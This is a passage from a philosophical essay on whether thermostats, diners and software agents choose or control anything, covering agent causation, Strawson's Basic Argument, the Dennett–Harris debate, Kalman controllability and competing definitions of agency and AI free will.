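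Chisholm distinguishes *transeunt* causation, in which one event causes another, from *immanent* causation, in which an agent causes an event. In Aristotle's example, a staff moves a stone, a hand moves the staff and a man moves the hand. Physiologists can add the muscles and the nerves, but Chisholm thinks that somewhere in the chain, presumably in the brain, the man causes an event that no other event causes. He concludes that each of us, when we act, is "a prime mover unmoved", which is how theologians describe God.

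If no change in the diner brings about the brain event, it is hard to say how her causing it differs from its simply happening. Chisholm admits that the agent does nothing to cause the event, but answers that all causation raises the same problem, since it is also hard to say what we add to "the flood came and then the dam broke" when we say that the flood *caused* the break. But we can compare dams that floods have hit with dams that they haven't, and we can warm a room to see whether the thermostat opens its circuit. No comparison would show whether the diner caused the choice of soup or it happened by chance. In 1995 Chisholm wrote that he had been mistaken to think causation by agents could not be reduced to causation by events.

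Even on his original view, choices may be rare, because he allowed that our desires leave us no alternative perhaps more often than not. If the diner's dislike of eating fish two days running left her no alternative, she made no choice in the strict sense at lunch, whether or not determinism is true in general.

### The Basic Argument

Reid's remark about Cato is more damaging than he intended, because nobody else made their own constitution either. Galen Strawson, in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, used this thought to argue that nobody is ever truly responsible for anything. He calls it the Basic Argument and has stated it in many ways. The steps below follow the version that has become best known, which Klemick, in *Two Sorts of Self-Creation*, also uses, with the regress spelled out:

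1. In any situation, you do what you do because of the way you are.
2. So to be ultimately responsible for what you do, you must be ultimately responsible for the way you are, at least in the mental respects that matter.
3. To be ultimately responsible for the way you are, you must have deliberately made yourself that way.
4. But you would have done so because of the way you already were, and you would have to be ultimately responsible for that too.
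5. This can't go back forever, and nothing can be the cause of itself.
6. So you can't be ultimately responsible for what you do.

Suppose the diner prefers soup because years ago she trained herself to eat lighter food. She did that because she already cared about her health, and that concern came from her parents, an illness, or an earlier decision with causes of its own.

The argument applies whether determinism is true or false. In a passage that The Information Philosopher quotes, Strawson describes people who think that true responsibility is impossible in either case, and calls their argument very strong. If a random event in her brain had given the diner her taste for soup, she still wouldn't have made herself. Treating her as Chisholm's prime mover doesn't obviously avoid the problem either. If she causes the brain event because of the way she is, step 2 applies, and if she causes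 it for no reason, it's hard to see why she should get any credit.

Strawson's argument requires *ultimate* control, which means control over one's reasons, over whatever produced them, and so on back to the beginning. This is far more than control in the agent's sense, the power to decide for one's own reasons. People who accept Strawson's conclusion can therefore grant that we control a great deal. Pereboom (2017), in *Response to Daniel Dennett on Free Will Skepticism*, agrees that determined agents could shape, control and cause their actions in robust ways, and denies them only a further kind of control. Strawson has said in an interview that millions of people are thoroughly responsible for what they do in a weaker, everyday sense, and he doesn't claim that this sense is a metaphor.

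The step to question is Step 2, which says that I can be responsible for an action only if I am responsible for everything that led to it. Hartman argues in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* that common sense sometimes supports this requirement and sometimes contradicts it. This seems right, since people soften toward a cruel man when they hear about his childhood, but most of them still blame him.

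Strawson's most persuasive support for the strict standard is a description of how choosing feels. In *Moral responsibility without free will*, he asks you to imagine arriving at a bakery with your last ten dollars to buy the only cake left, while someone on the steps shakes a tin for Oxfam. What you do next seems entirely up to you. I doubt that anyone who pictures this would disagree, if "you" means the person with the ten dollars. But the feeling is about whether to buy the cake or donate the money. It includes nothing about having created your own character, so it's weak evidence that choosing, as we experience it, requires self-creation.

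If we defined choice by ultimate control, no possible being could choose anything. The diner, the thermostat and any possible program would be alike in this respect, and none of them would count as choosing. Ben would be right about all three cases, but like Malcolm's biologist, he would have to coin a new word, in his case to distinguish the diner from the thermostat.

### Atlantis and Sicily

In his book *Free Will* (2012), the American writer Sam Harris told a general audience that free will is an illusion. Daniel Dennett replied in January 2014 with a long review, which a journal later printed as *Reflections on Sam Harris' "Free Will"* (2017). Harris answered within weeks of the review in *The Marionette's Lament* (2014). Dennett called Harris "a compatibilist in everything but name", and the two agreed on a lot. Both thought randomness can't make anyone free, voluntary actions differ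 importantly from involuntary ones, and society should lock up dangerous people.

Harris thinks compatibilists have changed the subject. He compares them to philosophers who, in a world where nearly everyone believes in Atlantis, announce that Atlantis is real because it is the island of Sicily. Their claims about Sicily may be true and interesting, but people cared about Atlantis because they believed an advanced civilization had vanished under the sea, and that never happened to Sicily. Similarly, he says, people feel that they could have done otherwise with everything exactly as it was, and compatibilists use the term "free will" for something else.

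Dennett prefers to compare free will to the sun. When people learned that the sun doesn't go round the earth, they didn't conclude that there was no sun. He agrees that the popular idea of free will is confused, and he wants to repair it by asking which kinds of freedom are worth wanting. He concludes that they are abilities. J. L. Austin, for example, once missed a short putt and was sure he could have holed it. To test this, Dennett says, we would have him try ten similar putts, and if he sank nine we'd agree. The wind and the grass would have to differ a little each time, because an ability persists when conditions vary, and we would learn nothing about his golf by replaying the identical moment.

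He treats choosing in the same way. A bridge player thoughtlessly plays her ace when she should have played a six. She was still free to play the six, because she would have played it if the cards had called for it and she had noticed. A mechanical doll that always plays its highest card would not be free to play the six, because it would play the ace whatever happened.

Harris replies that free will resembles the old theory that the sun goes round the earth, not the sun itself. He accepts Dennett's reading of "could" but says there is another, on which Austin could not have holed the very putt he missed. He thinks that if a murderer could not have refrained with his brain exactly as it was, locking him up may be sensible but hating him is irrational.

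Which comparison is better depends on what people are talking about. Atlantis exists only in a story, so without the sunken city the name refers to nothing. But anyone can point at the sun, whatever they believe about it. Choosing seems to be like the sun, because we can point at a woman hesitating over a menu. The power to have ordered the fish instead, with the entire universe unchanged, is more like Atlantis, since nobody has ever observed it. So Harris is right that compatibilists leave this power out, and they should admit that to anyone who believed in it, but it doesn't follow that the woman never chose. How many people do believe in this power is disputed, and Harris relies mostly on introspection and on the objections he hears.

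Harris does sometimes draw that conclusion. He wrote in his book that he hadn't consciously chosen coffee over tea, because events in his brain had made the choice for him. He also wrote that you aren't in control if you don't know what your soul is going to do next. Dennett convincingly answers that a driver is in control of her car even though she can't say in advance exactly how she'll respond to the next bend.

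Dennett also goes too far in claiming that, in real life, "could have done otherwise" never refers to a replay of the same moment. Someone lying awake after a car crash may well be wondering about exactly that. And if a kind of freedom is worth wanting, that may be a reason to adopt it as the definition of "free will", but it doesn't show that people already use the term that way. Immortality might be worth wanting too, but we don't redefine it as a long and healthy life.

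Dennett and Harris would still disagree if they stopped using the phrase "free will". Dennett thinks some people deserve punishment, though not in any absolute sense, while Harris thinks only its effects can justify it. In *Response to De Caro, Lavazza, Lemos, and Pereboom*, Dennett complains that Harris has largely failed to explain how our institutions of punishment and reward should change. The complaint has some merit, but it doesn't show that Harris is wrong about desert. Others reject the terms of the debate. Lemos (2017), in *A Libertarian Response to Dennett and Harris on Free Will*, thinks Harris dismissed undetermined free will without understanding its best defenders. Peter van Inwagen holds that both camps ought to mean the same thing by the phrase "free will".

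### A thermostat with three beliefs

So far the strict sense has depended on where an action comes from, but the American philosopher John Searle based his on what goes on in a mind. Philosophers call a mental state *intentional* if it is about something, as a belief that it's raining is about the weather. This is broader than doing something on purpose. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle contrasts saying "I am thirsty" with saying that my lawn is thirsty. The first describes a state that really is about water, which he calls *intrinsic* intentionality. The lawn only behaves *as if* it wanted water. Searle insists that as-if intentionality isn't a kind of intentionality, because if it were, everything would have some. Even a river behaves as if it were trying to reach the sea.

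In 1979 the computer scientist John McCarthy wrote that even machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. When John Searle asked him which beliefs his own thermostat had, McCarthy named three: it's too hot in here, it's too cold in here, and it's just right in here. McCarthy meant that it is useful to describe machines this way, and most useful when we don't fully know how they work. Searle took this as a claim about minds and thought it was absurd. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he argued that the study of the mind begins with the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that gives beliefs to both has failed to explain what it set out to explain.

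I think Searle has the better argument about the thermostat, partly because almost nobody seriously disputes his premise that thermostats lack beliefs. But he can't argue the same way about the software agent, because people disagree about whether it has beliefs. For programs he has a separate argument, the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook for matching symbols. He understands none of the Chinese, so Searle concludes that following rules for symbols isn't enough for understanding.

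### Sampling and choosing

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) applies these ideas to large language models, the programs behind most current software agents. Joseph Keshet, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, argues that moral responsibility requires an agent who can commit itself to what it does, which takes intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard its actions as its own. For questions of responsibility, he equates free will with this kind of agency. He argues that models built on the transformer, the usual design for such programs, have neither, so they lack free will and we shouldn't hold them responsible. In his view, responsibility stays with the people and institutions that build and use them.

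His title refers to how these programs produce text. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and a separate procedure picks one. Suppose that when the user asks for 17 percent of her bill, the model gives the calculator's name a probability of 0.97 and the web search's name 0.03. If the procedure always takes the most likely token, the program will call the calculator every time. If the procedure draws at random according to the probabilities, the program will call the search about three times in a hundred. Keshet says nobody should mistake this variation for choice, because randomness doesn't make anything the author of what it does. He is clearly right, and Strawson and Dennett would both agree.

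If unpredictability doesn't support the program's claim to agency, Keshet shouldn't count its predictability as evidence against that claim, so his whole case depends on the premise that the program lacks intentionality and ownership. He supports this premise with Searle's argument about symbols and with the way the models learn, which he describes as predicting the next token of human text without any sampling. That describes only the first stage of training. Developers now usually add reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own attempts and they adjust it according to how the attempts score. This doesn't show that the model understands anything, but it does mean that the model hasn't learned only by imitating text.

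Keshet considers an objection from functionalists, who hold that a state is a belief because of its causal role, so a machine with the right organization would have beliefs whatever it was made of. He answers that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't show that a system's states mean anything to it. This answers behaviorists but not functionalists, who care about what happens between input and output. He adds that organization isn't enough without intrinsic meaning, which is exactly what functionalists deny.

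Keshet does better with the compatibilist objection that free will doesn't require indeterminism. He accepts it, but says that even compatibilists want a free agent to respond to reasons and to regard its actions as its own, whereas the models follow statistical correlations. But a mechanism built on statistics can have some sensitivity to what matters in the circumstances, which is how Dennett told the bridge player from the doll. The program will probably call the search if the user asks for the capital of Peru, and the calculator if she asks for 17 percent of something. Keshet can still say that the program doesn't recognize reasons *as* reasons or take any stand on its answers. He gives the example of a model that says one ought to keep promises and later justifies breaking them, with no capacity to reconcile the two. People contradict themselves too, so his argument depends on the missing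 capacity, which he asserts more than he shows.

### Whether the standard excludes people too

The program's input, settings and random numbers fix what it will do, so if it runs again with all of these the same, it will call the calculator again. The diner's brain and history made her order inevitable as well. Many people would like to say that the program doesn't choose because it is determined, but that reason seems to disqualify the diner too.

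One reply is that human brains may not be deterministic, but an engineer could make the program indeterministic too by taking its random numbers from a radioactive source. Nothing beforehand would then fix which tool it called, yet hardly anyone would think that it had begun to choose. To say that the diner chooses and the program doesn't, we would have to add that she causes her choice in Chisholm's special way and that the program doesn't, and nobody knows how to check this.

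Harris accepts the parity and uses it against Dennett. If freedom is doing whatever the past has led you to do, he says, a chimp or a computer has it, and so does a line of dominoes. That's a fair criticism of a very thin compatibilism. Dennett can answer that dominoes fall the same way whatever the circumstances call for, but by that standard, some programs do better than dominoes.

Keshet avoids the objection by not relying on determinism, but a version of it still applies to his argument. He describes the program as a process that computes likely tokens and concludes that it can't be deliberating. Someone could describe the diner as a mass of cells exchanging charged particles, and it wouldn't follow that she wasn't deliberating. Searle's answer was that brains have biological powers to produce minds, and that no program has those powers just by running. He may be right, but until someone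 says what those powers are, we can't look for them in anything else.

### Whether the definition settles the question in advance

If Ben defines choice as something only humans do, he rules out the software agent before anyone has read the log, so his definition is useless for an inquiry into machines. A definition that requires consciousness is better, though people often call it circular too. It excludes programs only if we add the premise that programs aren't conscious, which someone could argue for or against. Reid's version wasn't limited to humans either, since he thought God was an agent.

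Defenders of the strict sense can also point out that every definition excludes something. Chemists who define gold by its atomic number exclude fool's gold, and nobody accuses them of prejudice. But chemists can measure an atomic number, whereas there is no agreed test for consciousness, still less for whether a state is meaningful *to* the system that has it. Keshet's claim that there is "no evidence" of a first-person perspective in these models raises the question of what he would count as evidence. What the models write about themselves won't do, since they learned from what people write about themselves. If nothing a program did and nothing inside it could ever count, he has assumed his conclusion.

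This is a reason to separate the claim that choice requires consciousness from the claim that the program isn't conscious. Ben may require consciousness for choice, if he says so, but he then has to argue separately that the program isn't conscious. He also has to be as uncertain about whether it chooses as he is about whether it is conscious. Functional definitions, such as Christian List's proposed conditions for free will, avoid this difficulty, but someone who thinks consciousness is essential will say that they leave out the most important part.

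### Who chooses, strictly speaking

The thermostat doesn't choose in any of these senses, and it isn't an agent. Reid wouldn't even call it a cause of the warmth. It controls the temperature only in the loose sense that customary usage allows.

The diner example shows that there is more than one strict sense. If her brain and her history made the soup inevitable, Reid and Chisholm have to say that she didn't choose it. Strawson's argument implies that she could not be ultimately responsible for the order even if it had been undetermined, though he would still call her responsible in the everyday sense. She did choose by Keshet's standard, because she acted for a reason that meant something to her and can accept the result as her own.

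All of them would say that the software agent didn't choose the calculator, but for different reasons, and Ben can't just combine those reasons. If he says the program didn't choose because it was determined, he has to give up the claim that the diner chooses. Strawson's standard excludes the program only because it excludes everyone. To say that the diner chooses and the program doesn't, Ben has to rely on the claim that the program lacks a mind. That's plausible for a program that picks between a calculator and a web search, but it doesn't follow from the meaning of "choose", however strictly he uses the word.

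## The case for technical definitions

In 1758 the Swedish naturalist Carl Linnaeus reclassified whales from fish to mammals. People who called whales fish were right about what whales look like, but Linnaeus looked at other traits, such as their lungs and the milk they feed their young, and his grouping proved more useful. Someone who hears that a strange sea animal is a mammal can predict that it has to come up for air, which she couldn't have predicted from hearing that it lives in the sea. Most speakers eventually accepted the zoologists' classification, and a person who insists today that whales are fish is wrong.

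Many engineers and scientists want technical definitions for words like "control" and "agent". Searle's meaningful states and Chisholm's special kind of causation are very hard to check for in anyone. With a good technical definition, people know what to measure, and on this view they should accept the result even if it sounds odd.

The whale is a less tidy example than it seems, though. Many zoologists now classify animals strictly by descent, and by descent a lungfish is closer to a whale than to a salmon. Any group that contains lungfish, salmon and all the descendants of their common ancestor therefore also contains whales. These zoologists have to say either that whales are fish or that "fish" doesn't name a proper group. Ordinary speakers accepted Linnaeus's view that whales aren't fish but have ignored this newer conclusion, perhaps because it has no practical use for them.

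### Fruit flies that decide

Biologists use psychological words outside psychology, writing that fruit flies and plants decide, that neurons prefer one thing to another and that bacteria communicate. The American philosopher Carrie Figdor thinks they mean these words literally. In *On the Proper Domain of Psychological Predicates* (2017), she argues that we should take such claims literally by default, a view she calls Literalism and developed in her book *Pieces of Mind* (2018). According to Literalism, "decide" refers to the same thing in a fly as in a person.

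Some of the evidence is a loose likeness, of the kind that led physicists to picture the atom as a small solar system. Figdor, in *2. The Evidence*, a blog post about the book, distinguishes this from quantitative analogy, where the same mathematical model fits both cases. One of her examples is the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists developed for people making quick decisions between two options, such as whether a cloud of dots is moving left or right:

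dx = v dt + s dW

Here x is the evidence the person has gathered so far, v is the average strength of the incoming evidence, and s dW is random noise. She answers "left" when x reaches an upper boundary and "right" when it reaches a lower one. The model predicts that she will take longer and make more mistakes when the evidence is weak. In 2014 researchers at Oxford trained fruit flies to avoid an odor at one concentration and then made them choose between two concentrations. When the concentrations were close, the flies took longer and made more mistakes, much as the model predicts for people.

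Bennett and Hacker would say that only a whole animal can decide, so the fly can but its neurons can't. Figdor argues more generally in *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)* that although we may have learned about minds from people, it doesn't follow that people set the standard for having one. We already accept this for the senses, since nobody thinks that dogs hear only metaphorically just because their hearing differs from ours.

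The argument is weakest where it infers a shared property from a shared equation. A weight bouncing on a spring and the charge in a simple electrical circuit obey the same equation, but the charge isn't bouncing. Drayson (2020), in *Why I am not a literalist*, objects that Figdor relies on a controversial interpretation of what scientific models show, and that even if this interpretation were correct, it wouldn't prove that psychological words are changing as radically as she claims. The commentary *What do plants and bacteria want?* (2020) offers a more ordinary explanation of how biologists talk, which is that most of these uses only extend senses the words already had, possibly senses that concern behavior alone. "Choose," for example, can refer only to the behavior of selecting. In *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, Figdor challenges people who hold this view to draw a principled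 line between the two senses without just assuming she is wrong.

The software agent shows how little a good fit can prove. Economists often predict which of several options a person will take with this formula, where uᵢ is the value she puts on option i:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

Language models turn their scores into probabilities with the same formula. To get its probability of 0.97, the calculator's name would have to score about 3.5 points higher than the web search's. By Figdor's reasoning, this looks like evidence that the program chooses in the same sense as a shopper, though it is weaker evidence than the flies provide. Engineers put the formula into the program, as they do with programs that label photographs of cats, whereas nobody built the flies to match the drift-diffusion model. The thermostat doesn't match that model, because it gathers no evidence and doesn't take longer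 over close cases.

### Controllability

Control is where the technical approach works best. Engineers describe many machines by a list of n numbers, the state x, which changes partly by itself and partly in response to an input u:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, and B describes how the input acts on it. Engineers call such a system *controllable* if, for any starting state and any target state, some input takes it from one to the other in a finite time. In about 1960 the Hungarian-American engineer Rudolf Kalman showed how to find out without trying any inputs. The system is controllable exactly when the matrix

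[B, AB, A²B, ..., Aⁿ⁻¹B]

has rank n, which means that its columns point in n independent directions. The input pushes the state in the direction B. The system's own workings turn that push into a change in the direction AB, then A²B, and so on. Powers of A from the nth onward are combinations of the lower ones, so they add no new directions. If the columns don't cover all n dimensions by then, no input will ever reach the rest.

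The state of a cart on a frictionless track is its position and velocity. Its velocity changes its position, and its velocity stays constant unless something pushes the cart, so A = [[0, 1], [0, 0]], where each inner bracket is a row. A motor that pushes the cart acts on its velocity, so B = (0, 1). Then AB = (1, 0), and the test matrix is [[0, 1], [1, 0]], which has rank 2, so the cart is controllable. For example, the motor can move it one meter in two seconds and leave it at rest by accelerating it at one meter per second squared for the first second and braking equally hard for the next.

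If A stays the same but B = (1, 0), the system could describe a boat on a river. The state is the boat's position and the speed of the current, and the input is the boat's speed through the water. Now AB = (0, 0), so the matrix is [[1, 0], [0, 0]] and its rank is only 1. The pilot can take the boat anywhere along the river but cannot change the current.

This result doesn't depend on intention. The input can come from a driver, a timer or a gust of wind, and an empty cart with a working motor is controllable even if nobody ever switches the motor on. A controllable system also won't necessarily stay in the state the input puts it in. The motor can get the cart to the one-meter mark at one meter per second, but it can't hold the cart in that state, because a cart moving at that speed immediately leaves the mark.

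The state of the room with the thermostat is one number, the temperature. The furnace affects it, so B isn't zero, the rank is 1 and the room is controllable. But the theorem assumes inputs of any size in either direction, and a furnace can't cool, so the thermostat can't bring the room down to 15 degrees in July. Ann can now check her claim that the thermostat controls the temperature by calculation, within known limits. Ben has no reason to reject the calculation, since he was asking whether the thermostat decides anything for its own reasons, and the rank of a matrix is irrelevant to that question.

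### Whether a thermostat is an agent

Computer scientists have many definitions of agency but no equivalent of Kalman's theorem for it. The textbook definition that counts thermostats as agents, because they sense and act, comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence*. Russell and Norvig note that a pocket calculator also qualifies, since one could view it as choosing to display 4 when someone types 2 + 2, but that this view would hardly help anyone understand calculators. They offer the definition as a tool for analyzing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and everything else, so including thermostats doesn't count against it. They also say people expect more of a computer agent, including that it adapt to change and create goals, and a thermostat does neither.

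In 1995 Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings separated a weak notion of agency from a strong one. As Bent (2025) recounts in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, the weak notion requires a system to work on its own, interact with other agents, respond promptly to its surroundings, and take the initiative in pursuit of a goal. The strong notion adds human-like properties such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. A thermostat fails even the weak test because, although it works on its own and responds to the cold, it doesn't interact with other agents or take the initiative. The software agent probably just passes the weak test, because it exchanges messages with the user and calls the calculator to answer her. Whether it passes the strong test depends on whether it has beliefs, and Ann and Ben are no closer to agreeing about that.

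Some biologists and philosophers start from living things instead. In 2009, Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed three conditions for agency, which Fourie (2026) summarizes in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*. An agent has to mark itself off from its surroundings, without an observer drawing the boundary. It needs norms that come from what it needs to keep existing. And it has to actively regulate its interactions with the environment rather than just take part in them. A bacterium swimming toward sugar meets all three, since it builds its own membrane and dies if it runs out of food. A thermostat arguably regulates something, but its maker set its boundary, someone else chooses the temperature, and a freezing room doesn't threaten its existence. The diner meets the conditions, and the software agent doesn't. In later work with Lola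 Almendros, Barandiaran concluded that current language models don't meet them either.

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed a causal test that defines agents as systems that would change their policy (the rule by which they act) if their actions had different effects on the world. Suppose an electrician connects the thermostat to an air conditioner instead of the furnace. When the room cools to 19 degrees, the thermostat closes the circuit as before, the room gets colder, and the circuit stays closed. The thermostat hasn't changed its policy, so by this test it isn't an agent. But the homeowner would soon have it rewired, so the system passes the test if we count her as part of it. The diner is an agent on her own, because she would ask for fish if she knew that the kitchen was sending fish to everyone who ordered soup.

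The software agent is again harder. If someone swaps its tools so that the name "calculator" now runs the web search, but the tool descriptions still match the old names, the program will send the sum to the wrong place. It may or may not respond to the useless result by trying the other tool. But if its developers had trained it with the names swapped from the start, it would have learned to use them that way. So the result depends on whether the test covers one conversation or the whole process that produced the program. People who apply the test have to say which they mean, but that doesn't make the test defective.

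Another recent proposal shows how hard it is to keep everyday judgments out of a technical definition. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) divide systems into three classes. Class I systems have no memory and only scale their input, Class II systems have memory but follow fixed rules, and Class III systems have rules that change with their own past activity. On this account, only Class III systems can be agents, so thermostats can't. But the paper lists on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although a bang-bang thermostat is also one that switches fully on or off. The thermostat in Ann and Ben's example seems to belong in Class II because it has a simple kind of memory. At 20 degrees, its circuit may be open or closed, depending on whether the room was last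 at 19 or 21.

Kagan and colleagues also object that some existing definitions would count a sophisticated thermostat as an agent, though most people's intuition is that it isn't one. Many people who write about agency reason this way, as Searle did about whether thermostats have beliefs. But zoologists didn't give up the definition of a mammal because it included whales. If researchers adjust a definition of "agent" until it excludes thermostats, they are testing it against ordinary usage, and they can't then cite the definition to show that ordinary usage is right about thermostats. They can still argue that systems whose rules change behave differently in some important way, but that argument doesn't depend on what anyone calls a thermostat.

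### Free will as an explanation

The German philosopher Christian List has tried to do for free will what others have done for agency. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, sets three conditions:

- *Intentional agency*: the system acts toward goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- *Alternative possibilities*: it sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
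- *Causal control*: those states make the difference to what it does.

Causal control in turn requires that the diner wouldn't have ordered soup without the intention to have it, and that she still would have with the same intention in similar circumstances, say with another waiter. The exact pattern of activity in her brain doesn't meet the first condition, because she would probably have ordered soup anyway if one neuron had fired a moment later.

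The second condition seems impossible to meet if determinism is true. List answers that what is possible depends on the level of description. Let σ be the function that takes each complete physical state of the world to a description of what the people in it believe, want and do. Many physical states have the same description. Two physical histories h and h′ can therefore match in every psychological respect up to a time t, so that σ(h(s)) = σ(h′(s)) for every s ≤ t, and then diverge, with soup in one and fish in the other. Each history is deterministic, but the diner's psychological past is consistent with both, and for List this is enough to make both orders possible for her. (The same is true of heads and tails if we describe a coin toss only roughly, but a coin fails the other two conditions.)

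An incompatibilist will say that the physical past has to stay fixed too. Birch (2020), in *Free Will and the Cross-Level Consequence Argument*, points out that List's definition of possibility leaves this out from the start. So it gives compatibilism a precise form but can't be an argument for it. Jonathan Birch then uses List's own apparatus against him, on the assumption that people can do only what is physically possible at the time. Applied to the diner, his argument goes roughly like this:

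1. If determinism is true, the first state of the universe, the laws of physics and the function σ together entail that she orders the soup.
2. Nothing she can do would make any of those three different.
3. So she can't do anything but order the soup.

Birch admits that List could reject the assumption about physical possibility. But then Birch and List are disagreeing about what "can" means, as Chisholm and the compatibilists were, and the notation hasn't helped them agree.

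To decide whether a system meets his three conditions, List asks whether we have good reason, in explaining what it does, to treat it as an agent that chooses between alternatives and controls its actions. Like McCarthy, he allows that we could describe a thermostat as having beliefs, but he thinks the mechanical explanation is just as good and arguably simpler, so we shouldn't credit the thermostat with free will. We usually can't explain what people do without referring to their reasons and choices. List's friends can predict that he will order a non-alcoholic drink, because they know he doesn't care for alcohol, but he sees no reason to think this makes the choice any less his.

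List also excludes a chess-playing computer, because we can describe it as a function that takes each position to the next. This argument is less convincing, because every deterministic program is a function from inputs to outputs, including those List thinks might qualify. In practice, nobody predicts a strong chess program's moves by working through its code, and commentators explain them by what the program is trying to do. List concedes in a footnote that if we need the program's objective to write the function down, we may not have eliminated choice from the description.

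The test also seems to depend on who is explaining. If researchers learned to read a language model as easily as Ann and Ben read the wiring diagram, the mechanical explanation might become the better one, and the model would lose its free will without having changed. List can answer, as he does about agency, that a good explanation is evidence of free will and not what free will consists of. The researchers would then have discovered that the model never had free will.

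In *Artificial intelligence and free will*, the philosopher Frank Martela (2025) applies List's conditions to two systems that do more than pick a tool. One is Voyager, which uses a language model to play the video game Minecraft. It sets itself tasks, writes code to carry them out, revises the code when the game reports an error and saves what works. The other is Spitenik, a fictional assassin drone. Martela argues that the only viable way to explain either of them is to suppose that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. He calls this *functional* free will and says it doesn't require consciousness.

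This is plausible for Voyager. If it hadn't set itself the task of making a pickaxe, it wouldn't have collected the wood, and with that task it would have collected wood in a different forest too. The case is much weaker for the restaurant bill. "It chose the calculator because the user wanted a percentage" is a good explanation, but so is "its training made calls to the calculator likely after requests for arithmetic", which is hardly any longer. List's test doesn't clearly favor either explanation.

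In *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), two philosophers of science at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran argue that List confuses functional autonomy with free will. His conditions, they say, describe functional autonomy, which is the ability to pursue fixed goals flexibly and without help. They say the kind of free will that supports responsibility also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in the light of values. They think this ability requires consciousness and emotions such as guilt and pride, and that no current program has it. They worry that confusing the two will let developers say "the system decided, not us".

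List can reply that he distinguishes free will from moral responsibility himself. On his account, free will is necessary for responsibility but not sufficient, since responsibility also requires a capacity for moral thought. So he doesn't simply confuse the two. But he appeals to responsibility when he defends his definition, saying that it captures what judges look for and that people who are drunk or acting under a compulsion don't meet it. It isn't clear that his test excludes these people. A drunk man who drives home does so because he wants to get there and thinks he can manage it, and those beliefs and desires adequately explain what he does. If courts excuse some people whose behavior we explain in this way, they must be looking for something the explanatory test doesn't measure.

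The worry about developers also has some basis. *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Aalto University's press release on Martela's paper, suggested that moral responsibility may move from the developer to the AI agent. Martela was more careful in an interview for ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*. He compared the developer to the owner of a dog that attacks a child, and said that we can blame a drone but its developer keeps the main responsibility.

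### Programs that look better than they are

Programmers tend to give the parts of their programs flattering names. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott called these names wishful mnemonics. A researcher who names the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND has assumed what he was supposed to show. McDermott advised him to name it G0034 instead, and see whether he could still convince anyone that it understood something. He thought the name of the General Problem Solver, a famous early program, had caused needless excitement, and that its makers should have called the program the Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher.

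The warning applies to Martela's description of agents as language models combined with "memory, planning, and execution units". A file that stores earlier messages is useful, but people who read that a program has a memory may expect it to remember as they do. The warning also applies to the log Ann and Ben are reading. If the programmer had named one step CHOOSE_TOOL, Ann could cite the name, but only as evidence of the programmer's opinion.

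McDermott's advice supports technical definitions whose results don't depend on what things are called. Kenton and colleagues' test meets this standard because it depends on what a program would do if its actions had different effects. Likewise, the rank of Kalman's matrix wouldn't change if engineers called controllability "G0034". List's test is more easily swayed by names. A program whose parts have names like "goal" and "plan" is easier to explain as an agent, so a reader may mistake the convenience of the labels for evidence about the program.

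Even a well-defined term can mislead people who know the word from somewhere else. In *Apply Rich Psychological Terms in AI with Care* (2019), the philosophers Henry Shevlin and Marta Halina asked AI researchers to be cautious with words such as "awareness", "agency" and "theory of mind", the ability to attribute mental states to others. Psychologists have argued since 1978 about whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, and have worked hard to rule out simpler explanations of what the animals do. A computer scientist may define the term as success at predicting where a simulated character will move next. Her definition is clear and her result may be correct, but a psychologist who reads her title will think she has shown much more.

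One reply is that every science borrows words, and that people accept that "work" has a technical meaning in physics. But physics students learn that meaning early in their courses, where they are taught that a man holding a heavy box motionless does no work on it. AI researchers also publish for journalists, lawmakers and customers, most of whom will never see the definition. Figdor would say that the psychologist may have to revise her standard, and sometimes that will be right. It would still help if the computer scientist gave her measure a plainer name until someone had compared it with that standard.

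### A word with too many definitions

Wooldridge and Jennings warned in 1995 that "agent" might become a "noise term". Brinnae Bent, a researcher at Duke University, thinks this has happened. Bent describes two papers from one AI conference that both have agents in their titles. In one, the agents are language models linked in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, and in the other they learn to play hide-and-seek by trial and error. Companies don't agree either. Anthropic defines agents as systems in which language models direct their own processes and tool use, "maintaining control over how they accomplish tasks". LangChain, which makes software for building such systems, says an agent uses a language model to "decide the control flow" of an application. Both definitions contain words that Ann and Ben are already arguing about, so neither will help them.

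Bent proposes three minimum requirements for an agent. It must change its environment in a lasting and measurable way, pursue goals that adapt to circumstances by planning several steps, and keep track of the state of its environment from one interaction to the next. Systems that meet all three are then rated on five scales, including one for autonomy. A robot vacuum cleaner qualifies, at a modest level. The thermostat warms the room but fails because it plans nothing. The program that works out 17 percent of a bill, which most people in the industry call a software agent, also fails because it makes no lasting change, plans only a single step and, unless someone has given it a memory, starts afresh with each user.

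They aren't likely to stop. Bent expects resistance and doesn't suggest enforcing the framework, but she hopes researchers will adopt it because it's useful. She asks them at least to say which of the five scales they are writing about, which is good advice even for people who reject her minimum requirements. But it's hard to fix the problem of too many definitions by adding another, and others have proposed different solutions. Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, also wants a narrower meaning, but one closer to how philosophers use the word. In that sense, an agent is something that things can be "up to".

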